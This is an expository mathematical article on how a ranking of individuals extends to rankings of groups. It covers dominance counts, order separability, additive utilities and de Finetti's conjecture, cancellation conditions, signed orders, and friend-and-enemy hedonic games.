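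Readers can check the smallest case by hand with *Touchard's Drunkard* (Dershowitz, 2016), which lists the four-step walks of a drunk in Nice who starts and ends on the seafront promenade and never steps into the sea. Each of the 42 walks corresponds to a pair of groups of the same size, drawn from four people, in which the first dominates the second. Sixteen walks have no north or south steps and correspond to a group paired with itself. Another 24 have one north step and one south step and correspond to the 24 single replacements. The last two correspond to {a, b} over {c, d} and {a, c} over {b, d}. The walk for {a, d} over {b, c} is not on the list because it would go north, south, south, north and enter the sea at the third step.

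### Groups that share members are easier to compare

For groups with no members in common, the share of open comparisons grows with group size. Suppose two such groups have k people each, and every arrangement of the two groups in the ranking is equally likely. By a theorem of Chung and Feller, the number of positions in which the first group is ahead is equally likely to be any number from 0 to k. One group dominates the other only when this number is 0 or k, so a fraction (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the comparisons is open.

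*On Galton's Rank Order Test* (Sarkadi, 1961) gives a short proof. If the first group is ahead in at least one position, the proof swaps two adjacent blocks of the ranking, the shortest opening block that brings the running score to 1 and the shortest block after it that brings the score back to 0. The swap leaves the first group ahead in exactly one fewer position. Because the swap is reversible, each number of such positions from 0 to k must occur in equally many arrangements.

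Since shared members never affect a comparison, the same fractions apply to the people that two groups do not share. For groups of five from ten people, this gives:

| Members each group has that the other lacks | Comparisons | Fraction open | Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,150 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12,600 | 1/3 | 4,200 |
| 3 | 12,600 | 1/2 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 3,150 | 3/5 | 1,890 |
| 5 | 126 | 2/3 | 84 |

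The last column adds up to 12,474, as the formula requires.

The overall share of open comparisons can therefore mislead, because it weights every pair of groups equally. A committee that replaces one member at a time never faces an open comparison, but a voter choosing between two slates with no candidates in common often does.

### Finding the best group

Someone who only wants the best group may not need to settle the open comparisons. If any k people can be chosen, the top k dominate every other group of that size. The ranking can also be enough when rules limit which groups are allowed. Suppose a and b are scientists, c and d are lawyers, and a committee needs one of each. The pair {a, c} is the best choice because it dominates the other three permitted pairs, even though the comparison between {a, d} and {b, c} is still open.

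A theorem of Gale, stated in *Ranking and Rank Aggregation with Matroid Prefix Constraints* (2026), shows that for every possible ranking, one permitted group dominates all the others exactly when the permitted groups form the bases of a matroid. This means that all permitted groups have the same size, and that for any two permitted groups A and B, any member of A who is not in B can be replaced by some member of B who is not in A, and the result is still permitted. The dominant group is also the best under every additive utility that fits the ranking. To find it, the chooser goes down the ranking and takes each person who can still be part of a permitted group with the people already chosen.

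Under other rules, the ranking can be too little to choose a group. If a and d will serve only with each other, and b and c likewise, the permitted pairs are {a, d} and {b, c}. Neither b nor c can replace a in the first pair, because {b, d} and {c, d} are not permitted. The chooser therefore needs to know more than the ranking to decide between {a, d} and {b, c}.

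## Do additive utilities satisfy order separability, and is the converse true?

Additive utilities always satisfy order separability, but the converse is false. Some preferences over groups satisfy order separability but cannot be produced by giving each person a number and adding up the numbers in each group. Such preferences exist even when all the groups have the same size. They also exist under strong independence, the stricter condition that adding the same outsiders to two groups never changes which one the chooser prefers.

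### Why additive utilities satisfy the condition

Let u(i) be person i's number and u(S) the total for group S. If i and j are both outside S, then

u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S ∪ {j}) = u(S) + u(i) − u(S) − u(j) = u(i) − u(j).

The members of S add the same amount to both totals, so they cancel. The group with i therefore has at least as high a total as the group with j exactly when u(i) ≥ u(j), that is, when i ranks at least as high as j. This is the strict form of order separability, and S can have any size.

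The same cancellation proves strong independence, because u(A ∪ C) − u(B ∪ C) = u(A) − u(B) whenever C shares no members with A or B. Strong independence in turn implies membership separability.

### What the numbers add to the ranking

The numbers carry strengths of preference, which the ranking lacks. In the running example, {a, d} has a higher total than {b, c} exactly when

u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d).

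A chooser with additive utilities therefore prefers {a, d} to {b, c} exactly when the difference in utility between a and b is bigger than the difference between c and d. The ranking a > b > c > d requires both differences to be positive but doesn't limit their sizes.

A preference over groups is additive if some additive utility produces it. Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* counts the additive preferences that fit one fixed ranking of individuals when everyone is welcome and no two groups tie. There are 14 for four people and 214,580,603 for seven.

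Different utilities can produce the same preference, since small changes to them usually leave every comparison unchanged. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011), in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*, describe this geometrically. The utilities that make two groups tie form a flat boundary in the space of all utilities, and each region between these boundaries corresponds to one additive preference.

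Comparisons between larger groups can narrow down the utilities if groups may contain several people of the same kind. Sertel and Slinko, in *Ranking Committees, Income Streams or Multisets*, consider a voter who ranks political parties and compares committees by how many members each party has. Suppose there are three parties, and a member of the best is worth 1, a member of the middle one γ and a member of the worst 0. A committee of five from the middle party is worth 5γ, while one with three from the best and two from the worst is worth 3. If the voter prefers the first committee, γ is above 3/5, and if the voter prefers the second, γ is below 3/5. Together, the comparisons between committees of five either determine γ exactly, as a fraction with a denominator of at most 5, or place it between two neighbouring fractions of this kind, such as 1/2 and 3/5.

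### Four people and groups of different sizes

The converse fails with just two people if some additions are unwelcome. A chooser with one job to fill may prefer hiring either a or b alone to hiring nobody, but prefer hiring nobody to hiring both. Order separability allows this, but additive utilities don't, because two positive utilities cannot have a negative total. When everyone is welcome, the simplest counterexample needs four people. Suppose a chooser gives a, b, c and d the scores 10, 5, 4 and 1, and values a group at the sum of its members' scores, plus 3 points if it has three or more members, perhaps because a committee needs a quorum of three.

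| Group | Members' scores | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| {b, c} | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| {a, d} | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| {b, c, d} | 10 | 3 | 13 |

So {a} is better than {b, c}, but {b, c, d} is better than {a, d}. No additive utility can produce both comparisons, because the first requires u(a) > u(b) + u(c), and adding u(d) to both sides puts {a, d} above {b, c, d}.

Order separability still holds. Replacing one person with another doesn't change the group's size, so the groups before and after the replacement get the same bonus, and their ranking depends only on the two people's scores.

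With three people who are all welcome, the responsive set extension leaves open only the comparison between {a} and {b, c}, and additive utilities can rank either group higher. With four, there are 78 ways to complete the extension into a full preference without ties. All 78 satisfy order separability, but only 14 can be represented by additive utilities.

### Triples compared by their middle member

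The converse is false even when all groups have the same size. Suppose seven judges are ranked from 1, the most generous, to 7, the least, and an athlete's score is the median of three judges' marks. The athlete compares panels of three by their middle-ranked judge, breaking ties by the most generous judge and then by the least generous.

This rule, one of a family of rules that compare positions in a fixed order of priority, satisfies order separability. If a better outsider replaces a member of a panel and both panels are sorted from best to worst, the new panel is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, so the first difference the athlete finds favours the new panel.

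But consider these two comparisons:

- {1, 2, 6} is better than {1, 3, 4}, because 2 ranks above 3.
- {3, 4, 7} is better than {2, 6, 7}, because 4 ranks above 6.

With additive utilities, judge 1's utility would cancel from the first comparison, leaving u(2) + u(6) > u(3) + u(4), and judge 7's would cancel from the second, leaving the opposite inequality.

The shared judge matters because it determines who is in the middle. Adding the generous judge 1 to {2, 6} puts 2, the better of the pair, in the middle, while adding the harsh judge 7 puts 6, the worse, there. Strong independence therefore fails, because however the athlete compares {2, 6} with {3, 4}, adding one of these two judges to both pairs reverses the comparison. Judge 5 is not used in the example, so six people are enough.

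### De Finetti's question

Every counterexample so far violates strong independence, so it is natural to guess that strong independence is enough for additivity. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti made the same guess about events instead of groups. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, traces it to his 1949 reply to the mathematician George Polya, who thought that numbers should have little role in describing beliefs. Using only judgements that one event is more likely than another, de Finetti conjectured that if such judgements are complete, transitive and strongly independent, and rank every uncertain event between the impossible and the certain, then some probability distribution agrees with all of them.

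This is the same question as the one about groups when adding any individual improves a group. Chevyrev and colleagues point out that dividing positive utilities by their total turns them into probabilities and leaves every comparison unchanged.

In *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets* (1959), Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture with an example that has five basic events. In terms of groups, take five people ranked a > b > c > d > e. One way to build the example is to give them the scores 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 and compare groups by total score. This leaves a few ties, and the chooser breaks them as follows:

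| Tied groups | Total score | The chooser prefers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, c} and {b, d, e} | 14 | {a, c} |
| {b, d} and {a, e} | 11 | {b, d} |
| {b, e} and {c, d} | 10 | {b, e} |
| {d, e} and {b} | 7 | {d, e} |

The other ties come from adding the same people to both groups in one of these rows. For example, {b, c} ties with {c, d, e}, and the chooser breaks that tie the same way as the tie between {b} and {d, e}. No three groups have the same total, so this gives a complete ranking of all 32 groups.

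The ranking satisfies strong independence. Adding the same outsiders to two groups doesn't change the difference between their totals, and if the totals are equal, the same tie-break applies before and after. But an additive utility would have to satisfy all four of these inequalities:

- u(a) + u(c) > u(b) + u(d) + u(e)
- u(b) + u(d) > u(a) + u(e)
- u(b) + u(e) > u(c) + u(d)
- u(d) + u(e) > u(b)

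Adding the left-hand sides gives u(a) + 2u(b) + u(c) + 2u(d) + 2u(e), and adding the right-hand sides gives the same sum. The four inequalities together therefore require this sum to be greater than itself. Conder and Slinko (2004) present the example with these four comparisons in *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*. Snow's version reverses all four, which leads to the same contradiction.

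### Why strong independence misses the contradiction

Adding the top and bottom inequalities gives u(a) + u(c) > 2u(b), so u(b) is below the midpoint of u(a) and u(c). Adding the middle two gives 2u(b) > u(a) + u(c), so u(b) is above that midpoint, and the four inequalities cannot all hold.

The chooser never faces this conflict, because no group contains b twice. Maclagan shows that under strong independence, two comparisons can be merged into one if the two better groups share no members and the two worse groups share no members. No two of the four comparisons meet this condition. For instance, {b, d} and {b, e} are the better groups in their comparisons, and both contain b.

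If groups could contain any number of copies of each person, the chooser would have to compare {a, c} with {b, b}, and the contradiction would become explicit. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports that Danilov and Martin independently proved that strong independence guarantees additivity in that setting. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) similarly tests for additivity by extending the comparisons to vectors of whole numbers and checking that no cycle appears.

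A limited number of copies may not be enough to guarantee additive utilities. Sertel and Slinko give an example with committees of two drawn from four parties, ranked 1 to 4. A voter prefers {1, 3} to {2, 2}, {2, 4} to {3, 3}, and {2, 3} to {1, 4}. With additive utilities, the gap between parties 1 and 2 would have to be bigger than the gap between 2 and 3, which would have to be bigger than the gap between 3 and 4, which would have to be bigger than the gap between 1 and 2. This is impossible, yet the voter's preference satisfies their counterpart of strong independence. Twelve preferences without ties satisfy this condition for committees of this kind, and two of them are not additive. Neither of the two can be extended to committees of three without breaking the condition.

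The preference in the five-person example is also very close to being additive. If the chooser preferred {b} to {d, e}, and changed only the tie-breaks that follow from this, the utilities 26, 24, 20, 12 and 9 would produce the whole preference. Of the sixteen ways to break the four basic ties, only the one in the table and its exact reverse give a preference that is not additive. An observer who looked at the comparisons one at a time would find nothing wrong.

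### Why four people cause no trouble

For four people who are all welcome, strong independence does guarantee additivity, and it is possible to check every case. The ranking a > b > c > d leaves ten comparisons open. Since shared members cancel under strong independence, these reduce to six questions:

- Is {b} better than {c, d}?
- Is {a} better than {c, d}, {b, d}, {b, c} or {b, c, d}? These are four separate questions.
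- Is {a, d} better than {b, c}?

The four groups compared with {a} are already in order, from {c, d} at the bottom to {b, c, d} at the top, so the chooser only has to decide where {a} belongs among them. For each position of {a}, the table shows how many ways there are to settle the remaining comparison, between {a, d} and {b, c}.

| Position of {a} | If {b} is better than {c, d} | If {c, d} is better than {b} |
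| --- | --- | --- |
| Below {c, d} | 0 | 2 |
| Between {c, d} and {b, d} | 2 | 2 |
| Between {b, d} and {b, c} | 2 | 2 |
| Between {b, c} and {b, c, d} | 1 | 1 |
| Above {b, c, d} | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

The zero is there because a ranks above b, so {a} is better than {c, d} whenever {b} is. The ones are there because if {a} is better than {b, c}, adding d to both makes {a, d} better than {b, c, d}, which is better than {b, c}.

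Utilities exist for all 14 cases. In one of the less obvious cases, {a} is worse than {c, d} but {a, d} is better than {b, c}. Utilities of 8, 6, 5 and 4 for a, b, c and d produce both comparisons, because 8 is less than 9 and 12 is more than 11. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that the result for four people or fewer also holds when the preference contains ties.

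### The cancellation conditions

The contradiction in the five-person example suggests a general test. It uses lists of comparisons in which A₁ is at least as good as B₁, A₂ is at least as good as B₂, and so on. A list can contain any number of comparisons and can repeat them. It is balanced if every person appears as often among the A groups as among the B groups. The cancellation conditions require that no comparison in a balanced list be strict.

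A complete preference over groups is additive exactly when it meets all of these conditions. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg discovered the result, and Dana Scott gave it its usual form in 1964.

Additive preferences satisfy order separability. In a balanced list, the A groups and the B groups have the same combined utility, so if each A group has at least as much utility as its B group, none can have more.

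Several familiar conditions are short cancellation conditions:

- Order separability concerns lists of two comparisons. If i is at least as good as j, but S ∪ {j} is strictly better than S ∪ {i}, the two comparisons form a balanced list.
- Strong independence also concerns lists of two, with whole groups in place of i and j.
- Transitivity concerns lists of three, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

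The quorum and the panel of judges each break a condition with two comparisons, and the five-person example breaks one with four, the fewest it could have used. Conder and Slinko report a proof by Peter Fishburn that, when there are no ties, strong independence, completeness and transitivity together rule out any violation with only two or three different comparisons. Suppose, for example, that three strict comparisons balance when each is used once. The first two then add up to the reverse of the third, with nobody counted twice. Strong independence allows the chooser to merge those two, so the chooser would have to hold both the third comparison and its reverse.

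The test can be adapted to incomplete preferences. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) uses a theorem Fishburn proved in 1969 about when some probability distribution agrees with every strict comparison, however it ranks the pairs left uncompared. If everyone's utility must be zero or more, additive utilities that agree with every strict comparison exist unless there is a list of strict comparisons in which nobody appears more often among the better groups than among the worse ones.

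Whether a chooser should meet the cancellation conditions depends on what the sets stand for. Snow defends the conditions for events by imagining someone who picks one event from each of several pairs and wants as many picks as possible to occur. If the list is balanced, equal numbers of picked and rejected events will occur whatever happens, so it is a mistake to expect more of the picks to occur.

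The argument is weaker for groups. Suppose a dean must fill four committees and can choose between two plans:

- {a, c}, {b, d}, {b, e} and {d, e}
- {b, d, e}, {a, e}, {c, d} and {b}

Each person serves equally often under both plans, but a dean with the preferences in the five-person example prefers each committee in the first plan to its counterpart in the second. This need not be a mistake, because the dean may think that people work better in some combinations than in others, and equal service doesn't rule that out. Additivity for groups is therefore a substantive assumption about how people's contributions combine.

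### Finding utilities with a linear program

A linear program finds the largest possible value of some quantity subject to inequalities that contain only sums and multiples of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the utilities and a margin t. The program looks for the largest t such that:

- u(A) − u(B) ≥ t whenever A is strictly better than B
- u(A) = u(B) whenever the chooser is indifferent
- every utility lies between −1 and 1

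The last condition prevents the program from increasing t just by scaling up all the utilities. Setting everything to zero is always allowed, so the maximum t is never negative. An additive utility exists exactly when this maximum is positive, and the solution then gives one.

In the five-person example, if we add the four constraints for the comparisons in the table, all the utilities cancel and we get 0 ≥ 4t, so t cannot be positive.

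Linear programming theory guarantees that every failure has an explanation of this kind. Whenever the best t is zero, we can multiply some of the constraints by weights and add them so that all the utilities cancel and only t remains. Every person enters a comparison with a coefficient of 1, 0 or −1, so we can choose weights that are fractions, and multiplying them by a common denominator makes them whole numbers. A weight of 3 then means using a comparison three times. The result is a balanced list with at least one strict comparison, which the cancellation conditions rule out.

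Conder and Slinko also give a geometric version, which turns each comparison into an arrow with one coordinate per person. The coordinate is 1 for someone only in the better group, −1 for someone only in the worse group and 0 for everyone else. If there are no ties, the preference is additive exactly when all the arrows lie strictly on one side of some flat surface through the origin. No such surface exists in the five-person example, because four of the arrows add up to zero.

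### How many conditions are needed?

No fixed number of cancellation conditions is enough for groups of every size. Fishburn studied how the number grows, for preferences without ties in which everyone is welcome. Let f(n) be the smallest number such that, for n people, it is enough to check balanced lists with up to f(n) different comparisons, each repeated as often as necessary. Fishburn found that f(5) = 4 and that, for every n from five upwards,

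n − 1 ≤ f(n) ≤ n + 1.

The upper bound goes back to Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg. The arrows for n people have n coordinates, so if some arrows add up to zero with positive weights, then some selection of at most n + 1 of them also does, with suitable new weights. The lower bound was harder to prove and needed a special construction. It means that as the number of candidates grows, the checks must eventually include more comparisons, so a test that looks for contradictions among, say, ten comparisons will miss some non-additive preferences.

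Fishburn conjectured that f(n) is always n − 1. Conder and Slinko confirmed this for six people but refuted it for seven by finding a preference that passes every check on up to six different comparisons but fails a check on seven. In another of their seven-person examples, the contradiction uses seven different comparisons, one of them twice.

More such exceptions are known. According to Slinko's survey, Conder later found that f(n) is at least n for every n from 7 to 13. Marshall, in *On the Existence of Extremal Cones and Comparative Probability Orderings*, constructed further examples in which the number of people is a prime that satisfies a condition from number theory. Computer checks confirmed the condition for 1,725 of the 1,842 primes between 132 and 16,000. Slinko lists whether f(7) is 7 or 8 as an open question.

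The list of conditions keeps growing because the conditions involve only comparisons between single groups. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) proves that a short, fixed list of axioms is enough for a language that also allows comparisons of sums of probabilities. Such a language can express directly that a and c together outweigh b counted twice.

### How common are additive preferences?

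Maclagan counted the strongly independent preferences and the additive ones for up to seven people. The table gives the figures for one fixed ranking of individuals, with everyone welcome and no ties between groups.

| People | Strongly independent | Additive | Not additive | Additive share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 546 | 516 | 30 | 95% |
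| 6 | 169,444 | 124,187 | 45,257 | 73% |
| 7 | 560,043,206 | 214,580,603 | 345,462,603 | 38% |

Conder and Slinko obtained the same figures for five and six people with a computer algebra system, and corrected Fishburn's published total of 561 for five people. Maclagan asks whether the additive share approaches zero as the number of people grows. The counts give every possible preference equal weight, so they don't measure how often real choosers have non-additive preferences.

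Scores can almost represent many non-additive preferences. In the five-person example, the scores 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 never put two groups in the wrong order, but they tie some groups that the chooser ranks strictly. Conder and Slinko found that such scores exist for all 30 non-additive preferences for five people and for 40,055 of the 45,257 for six people.

The other 5,202 are further from additivity. Slinko's results imply that each of them has a list of strict comparisons in which every person appears less often in the better groups than in the worse ones. A chooser who swapped each worse group for the better one would approve of every swap but end up with fewer places for every person, even though the chooser wants each of them included.

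## How are groups of different sizes and unwelcome members handled?

Order separability compares only groups of the same size, so even with transitivity it settles just 26 of the 120 comparisons in the running example. All 93 comparisons between groups of different sizes remain undecided, including {a} against {a, b}. To compare one person with two, a chooser needs more information than the ranking provides, starting with whether each person is worth having at all.

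### Welcome and unwelcome people

Barberà and colleagues use the empty set to distinguish welcome from unwelcome members. Person x is desirable if {x} ≻ ∅ and undesirable if ∅ ≻ {x}. These definitions apply only to one-person groups. The strict form of membership separability extends the distinction to larger groups, because adding a desirable person then improves any group and adding an undesirable person makes it worse.

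If everyone is above the line separating welcome from unwelcome members, the ranking can show that a larger group is better than a smaller one but never the reverse, since all the people might be almost equally valuable. If someone, say d, is below the line, a smaller group can be better than a larger one. For example, {a} is better than {b, d} because a is better than b and adding d makes a group worse.

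The number of comparisons that the ranking settles depends on where the line falls:

| People below the line | Settled | Open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 110 | 10 |
| d | 89 | 31 |
| c and d | 84 | 36 |
| b, c and d | 89 | 31 |
| All four | 110 | 10 |

The ranking of individuals settles fewer comparisons between groups when some people are welcome and others are unwelcome, because some groups then include both. For example, {a, b, d} is better than {a} if everyone is welcome, but if only d is unwelcome, the comparison depends on whether b does more good than d does harm, which the ranking doesn't show.

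Roth instead separates acceptable from unwelcome applicants by counting vacancies as members of a class. Barberà and colleagues explain that the college can put its own name in the ranking once for each possible vacancy and treat these entries as tied. The college would rather leave a place empty than give it to an applicant ranked below them.

Vacancies allow groups of different sizes to be compared position by position. Suppose the college has two places and ranks a > b > c > – > d, where "–" is a vacancy. Then {a, –} is better than {b, d} because it is better in both positions. The comparison between {a, –} and {b, c} is undetermined, because a is better than b but a vacancy is worse than c.

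### Sums and averages

A chooser with additive utilities can compare any two groups, but comparisons between groups of different sizes depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. Suppose a, b, c and d have utilities of 10, 5, 4 and 1. Then {a} beats {b, c} by 10 to 9. Adding 2 to everyone's utility changes no comparison between groups of the same size, because both totals rise equally, but {b, c} now beats {a} by 13 to 12. Subtracting 2 from the original utilities would make d's utility negative, and d unwelcome. We therefore cannot tell who is unwelcome from comparisons between groups of the same size alone.

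Averages don't have this problem, because adding 2 to everyone's utility adds 2 to every group's average. They also satisfy order separability, as does any score of the form

V(S) = g(|S|, u(S)),

where |S| is the number of members, u(S) is their total utility, and g increases with the total at each size. Exchanging a member for someone better raises the total and leaves the size unchanged, so the score rises. Sums, averages and sums with a quorum bonus all have this form.

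But averaging violates membership separability, because whether a newcomer helps or harms a group depends on the group's current average rather than on a fixed cutoff. If a group of n people has average m, adding someone with utility u changes the average to (nm + u)/(n + 1), which is higher than m exactly when u is higher than m. With the utilities above, adding b to {a} lowers the average from 10 to 7.5, while adding b to {c, d} raises it from 2.5 to about 3.3.

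Averaging also ranks {a} above every other group, including {b, c}, however small a's lead. This may suit a college that wants the highest average exam score, but the college would then have a reason to admit only one student and leave its other places empty. Summing makes more sense when each member adds something of their own, such as hours of work.

### Signed orders

A zero line can show that b is worth having and d is not, but not whether b is worth having if d comes too. Fishburn (1992), in *Signed orders and power set extensions*, proposed asking the chooser for this information. In a signed order, each person x has a counterpart x*, meaning that x is kept out, and the chooser ranks the people and their counterparts in a single list. Placing x above y* means that having x on the committee matters more than keeping y off it.

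The list must be symmetric. If a is above b, then b* must be above a*, because a chooser who would rather include a than b should rather exclude b than a. The abstract of *Multiattribute signed orders* (1992) gives the example of someone who would like Jones but not Smith on a committee, and thinks it more important to exclude Smith than to include Jones. The signed order is

Smith* > Jones > Jones* > Smith.

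Because of the symmetry, the top half of a strict signed order determines the rest. This half lists each person once, with or without a star, in order of importance. For n people, there are n! possible orders of importance and 2ⁿ ways to place the stars, so three people have 48 strict signed orders, a figure also found in the *Linear signed order polytope* entry of the Encyclopedia of Combinatorial Polytope Sequences. Three people have only 6 plain rankings, or 24 with a zero line.

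Fishburn used signed orders to identify committees that are worth having as a whole. Barberà and colleagues set out the test. A committee is desirable if it meets three conditions:

- It has at least one desirable member.
- Each undesirable member can have a different desirable member as a partner, whose inclusion matters at least as much as the undesirable member's exclusion.
- If there are undesirable members, either at least one partner matters strictly more or the committee has a desirable member left over.

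The test for an undesirable committee is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose the top half of a signed order is a > e* > b > d* > c, so that a, b and c are welcome and d and e are not:

| Committee | Pairing | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, d, e} | a outweighs e, and b outweighs d | Desirable |
| {b, c, d, e} | e outweighs b, and d outweighs c | Undesirable |
| {a, c, d, e} | a outweighs e, but d outweighs c | Neither |

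The third committee poses the same problem as comparing {a, d} with {b, c} in the running example. Its benefits rank first and fourth in importance and its harms rank second and third, so the order doesn't determine whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

Every desirable committee then ranks above every undesirable one. Separability conditions are still needed to compare desirable committees with each other, even {a, b} with {b}. Still, a signed order requires little more information from the chooser than a ranking does, and Fishburn (2001), in *Signed orders, choice probabilities, and linear polytopes*, describes it as an aid to estimating preferences between subsets from limited information.

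### Friends, neutrals and enemies

Lang, Rey and colleagues (2015), in *Representing and Solving Hedonic Games with Ordinal Preferences and Thresholds*, ask players for less information than a signed order requires. A hedonic game models coalition formation when each player cares only about who is in their own coalition. Here, each player sorts the others into friends, neutrals and enemies, then ranks the friends and enemies separately, without comparing how much good a friend does with how much harm an enemy does.

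A coalition X is at least as good as a coalition Y for a player if:

- each friend in Y can have a different friend in X as a partner, who ranks at least as high; and
- each enemy in X can have a different enemy in Y as a partner, who ranks at least as low.

X must therefore have at least as many friends as Y and no more enemies. Lang and colleagues call the resulting partial order the generalised Bossong–Schweigert extension, after two authors who had studied the version without enemies. Kerkmann, Lang and colleagues renamed it the polarized responsive extension in *Hedonic Games with Ordinal Preferences and Thresholds* (2020).

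Comparing coalitions using vacancies gives the same order. Each coalition's list has its friends from best to worst, then blanks, then its enemies from least to most disliked, with enough blanks to make the two coalitions' lists equally long. X is at least as good as Y exactly when X's entry in every position ranks at least as high as Y's. This explains Lang and colleagues' result that X is strictly better than Y exactly when X has the higher total under every compatible additive utility. Such a utility is positive for friends, zero for neutrals and negative for enemies, and follows the player's ranking.

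Neutral players make no difference, so {a} and {a, n} tie if n is neutral. *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals* (2022) makes the same assumption in a model without rankings of friends or enemies. Unlike a neutral player, a stranger may turn out to be good or bad company. *Friend- and Enemy-oriented Hedonic Games With Strangers* (2024) describes an earlier model in which an unknown player has a small positive or negative effect.

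The extension also rules out averaging. In fractional hedonic games, another model that Lang and colleagues discuss, each player assigns a value to every other player and 0 to themselves, then averages these values over the whole coalition. If a is worth 10 and c is worth 4, being with a is worth 10/2 = 5, but being with both is worth 14/3, or about 4.7. Adding c therefore makes the coalition with a worse, even though the player would rather be with c than alone. In the friends-and-enemies model, adding a friend always improves the coalition.

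### Two friends and one enemy

Suppose a player has two friends, a and b, with a > b, and one enemy, e. The player belongs to every coalition, so only the companions differ. There are eight possible groups of companions, which form 28 pairs to compare. Six pairs are between groups without e, which are ranked {a, b} ≻ {a} ≻ {b} ≻ ∅. Another six are between groups with e, which are ranked correspondingly as {a, b, e} ≻ {a, e} ≻ {b, e} ≻ {e}.

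The other 16 compare a group that contains e with one that doesn't. The table shows how each row's group compares with each column's group.

| | {a, b} | {a} | {b} | ∅ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, e} | Worse | Open | Open | Open |
| {a, e} | Worse | Worse | Open | Open |
| {b, e} | Worse | Worse | Worse | Open |
| {e} | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The ranking therefore settles 22 comparisons and leaves six open. In each open case, the group with e has better friends but also an enemy.

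If utilities are additive, the answers depend on h, the amount of harm e does. The table gives the condition for each open comparison and the result under each of three simple rules.

| Open comparison | Group with e is better if | Fewest enemies first | Friends minus enemies | Borda-like scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a, b, e} or {a} | u(b) > h | {a} | Tie | {a} |
| {a, b, e} or {b} | u(a) > h | {b} | Tie | Tie |
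| {a, b, e} or ∅ | u(a) + u(b) > h | ∅ | {a, b, e} | {a, b, e} |
| {a, e} or {b} | u(a) − u(b) > h | {b} | {b} | {b} |
| {a, e} or ∅ | u(a) > h | ∅ | Tie | Tie |
| {b, e} or ∅ | u(b) > h | ∅ | Tie | ∅ |

A signed order with a > e* > b would settle every comparison except the one between {a, e} and {b}. That comparison depends on whether h is smaller than u(a) − u(b), and the order only places h between u(b) and u(a).

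The two counting rules are for choosers who only sort people into good and bad. Arlegi and Dimitrov (2008), in *Dichotomous Preferences and Power Set Extensions*, assume that adding one good person to each of two groups, or one bad person to each, never changes which group is preferred, even if the newcomers are different people. The rule of friends minus enemies then follows if, for just one group, leaving out a good member is exactly as bad as adding a bad one. Removing the members that the two resulting groups share shows that a good person and a bad person together are worth the same as an empty group. Since all good people are interchangeable, and so are all bad people, every such pair cancels out, and the ranking depends only on the number of good people minus the number of bad people.

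That interchangeability makes the preference complete, but it also makes {a} and {b} tie, which is a serious drawback. The Borda-like scores of Lang and colleagues keep a ahead of b. In the variant used here, one of sixteen they suggest, the best friend scores the number of players in the game, the next friend scores one less, and the worst enemy scores minus the number of players. With four players, a, b and e score 4, 3 and −4. These scores settle nearly every comparison between groups, but they do so by convention, since the player never compared e with a or b.

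### Possible and necessary stability

Lang and colleagues also analyze stability without settling the open comparisons. They call a division of the players into coalitions possibly stable if it is stable under at least one completion of the players' preferences, and necessarily stable if it is stable under every completion.

The simplest requirement is individual rationality, which means that nobody would rather be alone. As the last column of the grid above shows, a player with an enemy and at least one friend in their coalition may or may not prefer to be alone, while a player with an enemy and no friend there certainly does. So a division is possibly individually rational exactly when every player who has an enemy in their coalition also has a friend there, and necessarily individually rational exactly when nobody has an enemy in their coalition.

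Nash stability requires that nobody wants to leave their coalition to join another existing one or to be alone. In one of the paper's examples, players 1 and 2 are friends and are neutral about player 3, who likes 1 and dislikes 2. Any stable division must keep 1 and 2 together. If player 3 would rather be alone than with both, leaving 3 alone is stable. If 3 would rather be with both, putting all three together is stable. A stable division exists in either case, but no single division is stable in both, so an organiser who has to announce the teams before knowing player 3's preference can't guarantee that they will be stable.

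An organiser can easily check whether a division is necessarily Nash stable by testing each player's possible moves one at a time. In *Stability in FEN-Hedonic Games for Single-Player Deviations*, Kerkmann and Rothe (2019) also found a fast way to check whether a division is possibly Nash stable, even though completing one comparison can force the answer to another. The method ranks each player's current coalition at least as high as every coalition that isn't already strictly better, and Kerkmann and colleagues prove that this never creates a contradiction. A division is therefore possibly Nash stable unless some player has a move that is certainly an improvement.

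Finding a stable division is much harder. Deciding whether a possibly Nash stable division exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a necessarily Nash stable one exists. Individual stability is a weaker requirement that lets a coalition block a newcomer who would make one of its members worse off. A member objects exactly when the newcomer is an enemy, so it is always clear who would object. Even so, Kerkmann and Rothe proved that deciding whether a necessarily individually stable division exists is NP-complete.

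## Which other rules for ranking groups are responsive?

Comparing groups with additive utilities requires a number for every individual, but many other extension rules require only the ranking of individuals. Leximax, leximin and the Borda sum, which are among the best known of these, satisfy strict order separability. Rules based only on a group's best and worst members satisfy just the weak form, because the members in between don't affect the comparison.

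### Rules based on the best and worst members

The best-only rule compares two groups by their best members. It suits a voter who cares only about the one committee member who will represent them. *Computing and Testing Pareto Optimal Committees* (Aziz, Lang and Monnot, 2018) traces the rule's use in voting theory to methods for proportional representation. The worst-only rule compares two groups by their worst members. The same paper suggests it for a parent judging a set of films that a child will watch, since one bad film can outweigh several good ones.

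The worst-only rule, like the best-only rule, satisfies the weak form of order separability but not the strict one. For example, {a, d} ties with {b, d} although a is better than b.

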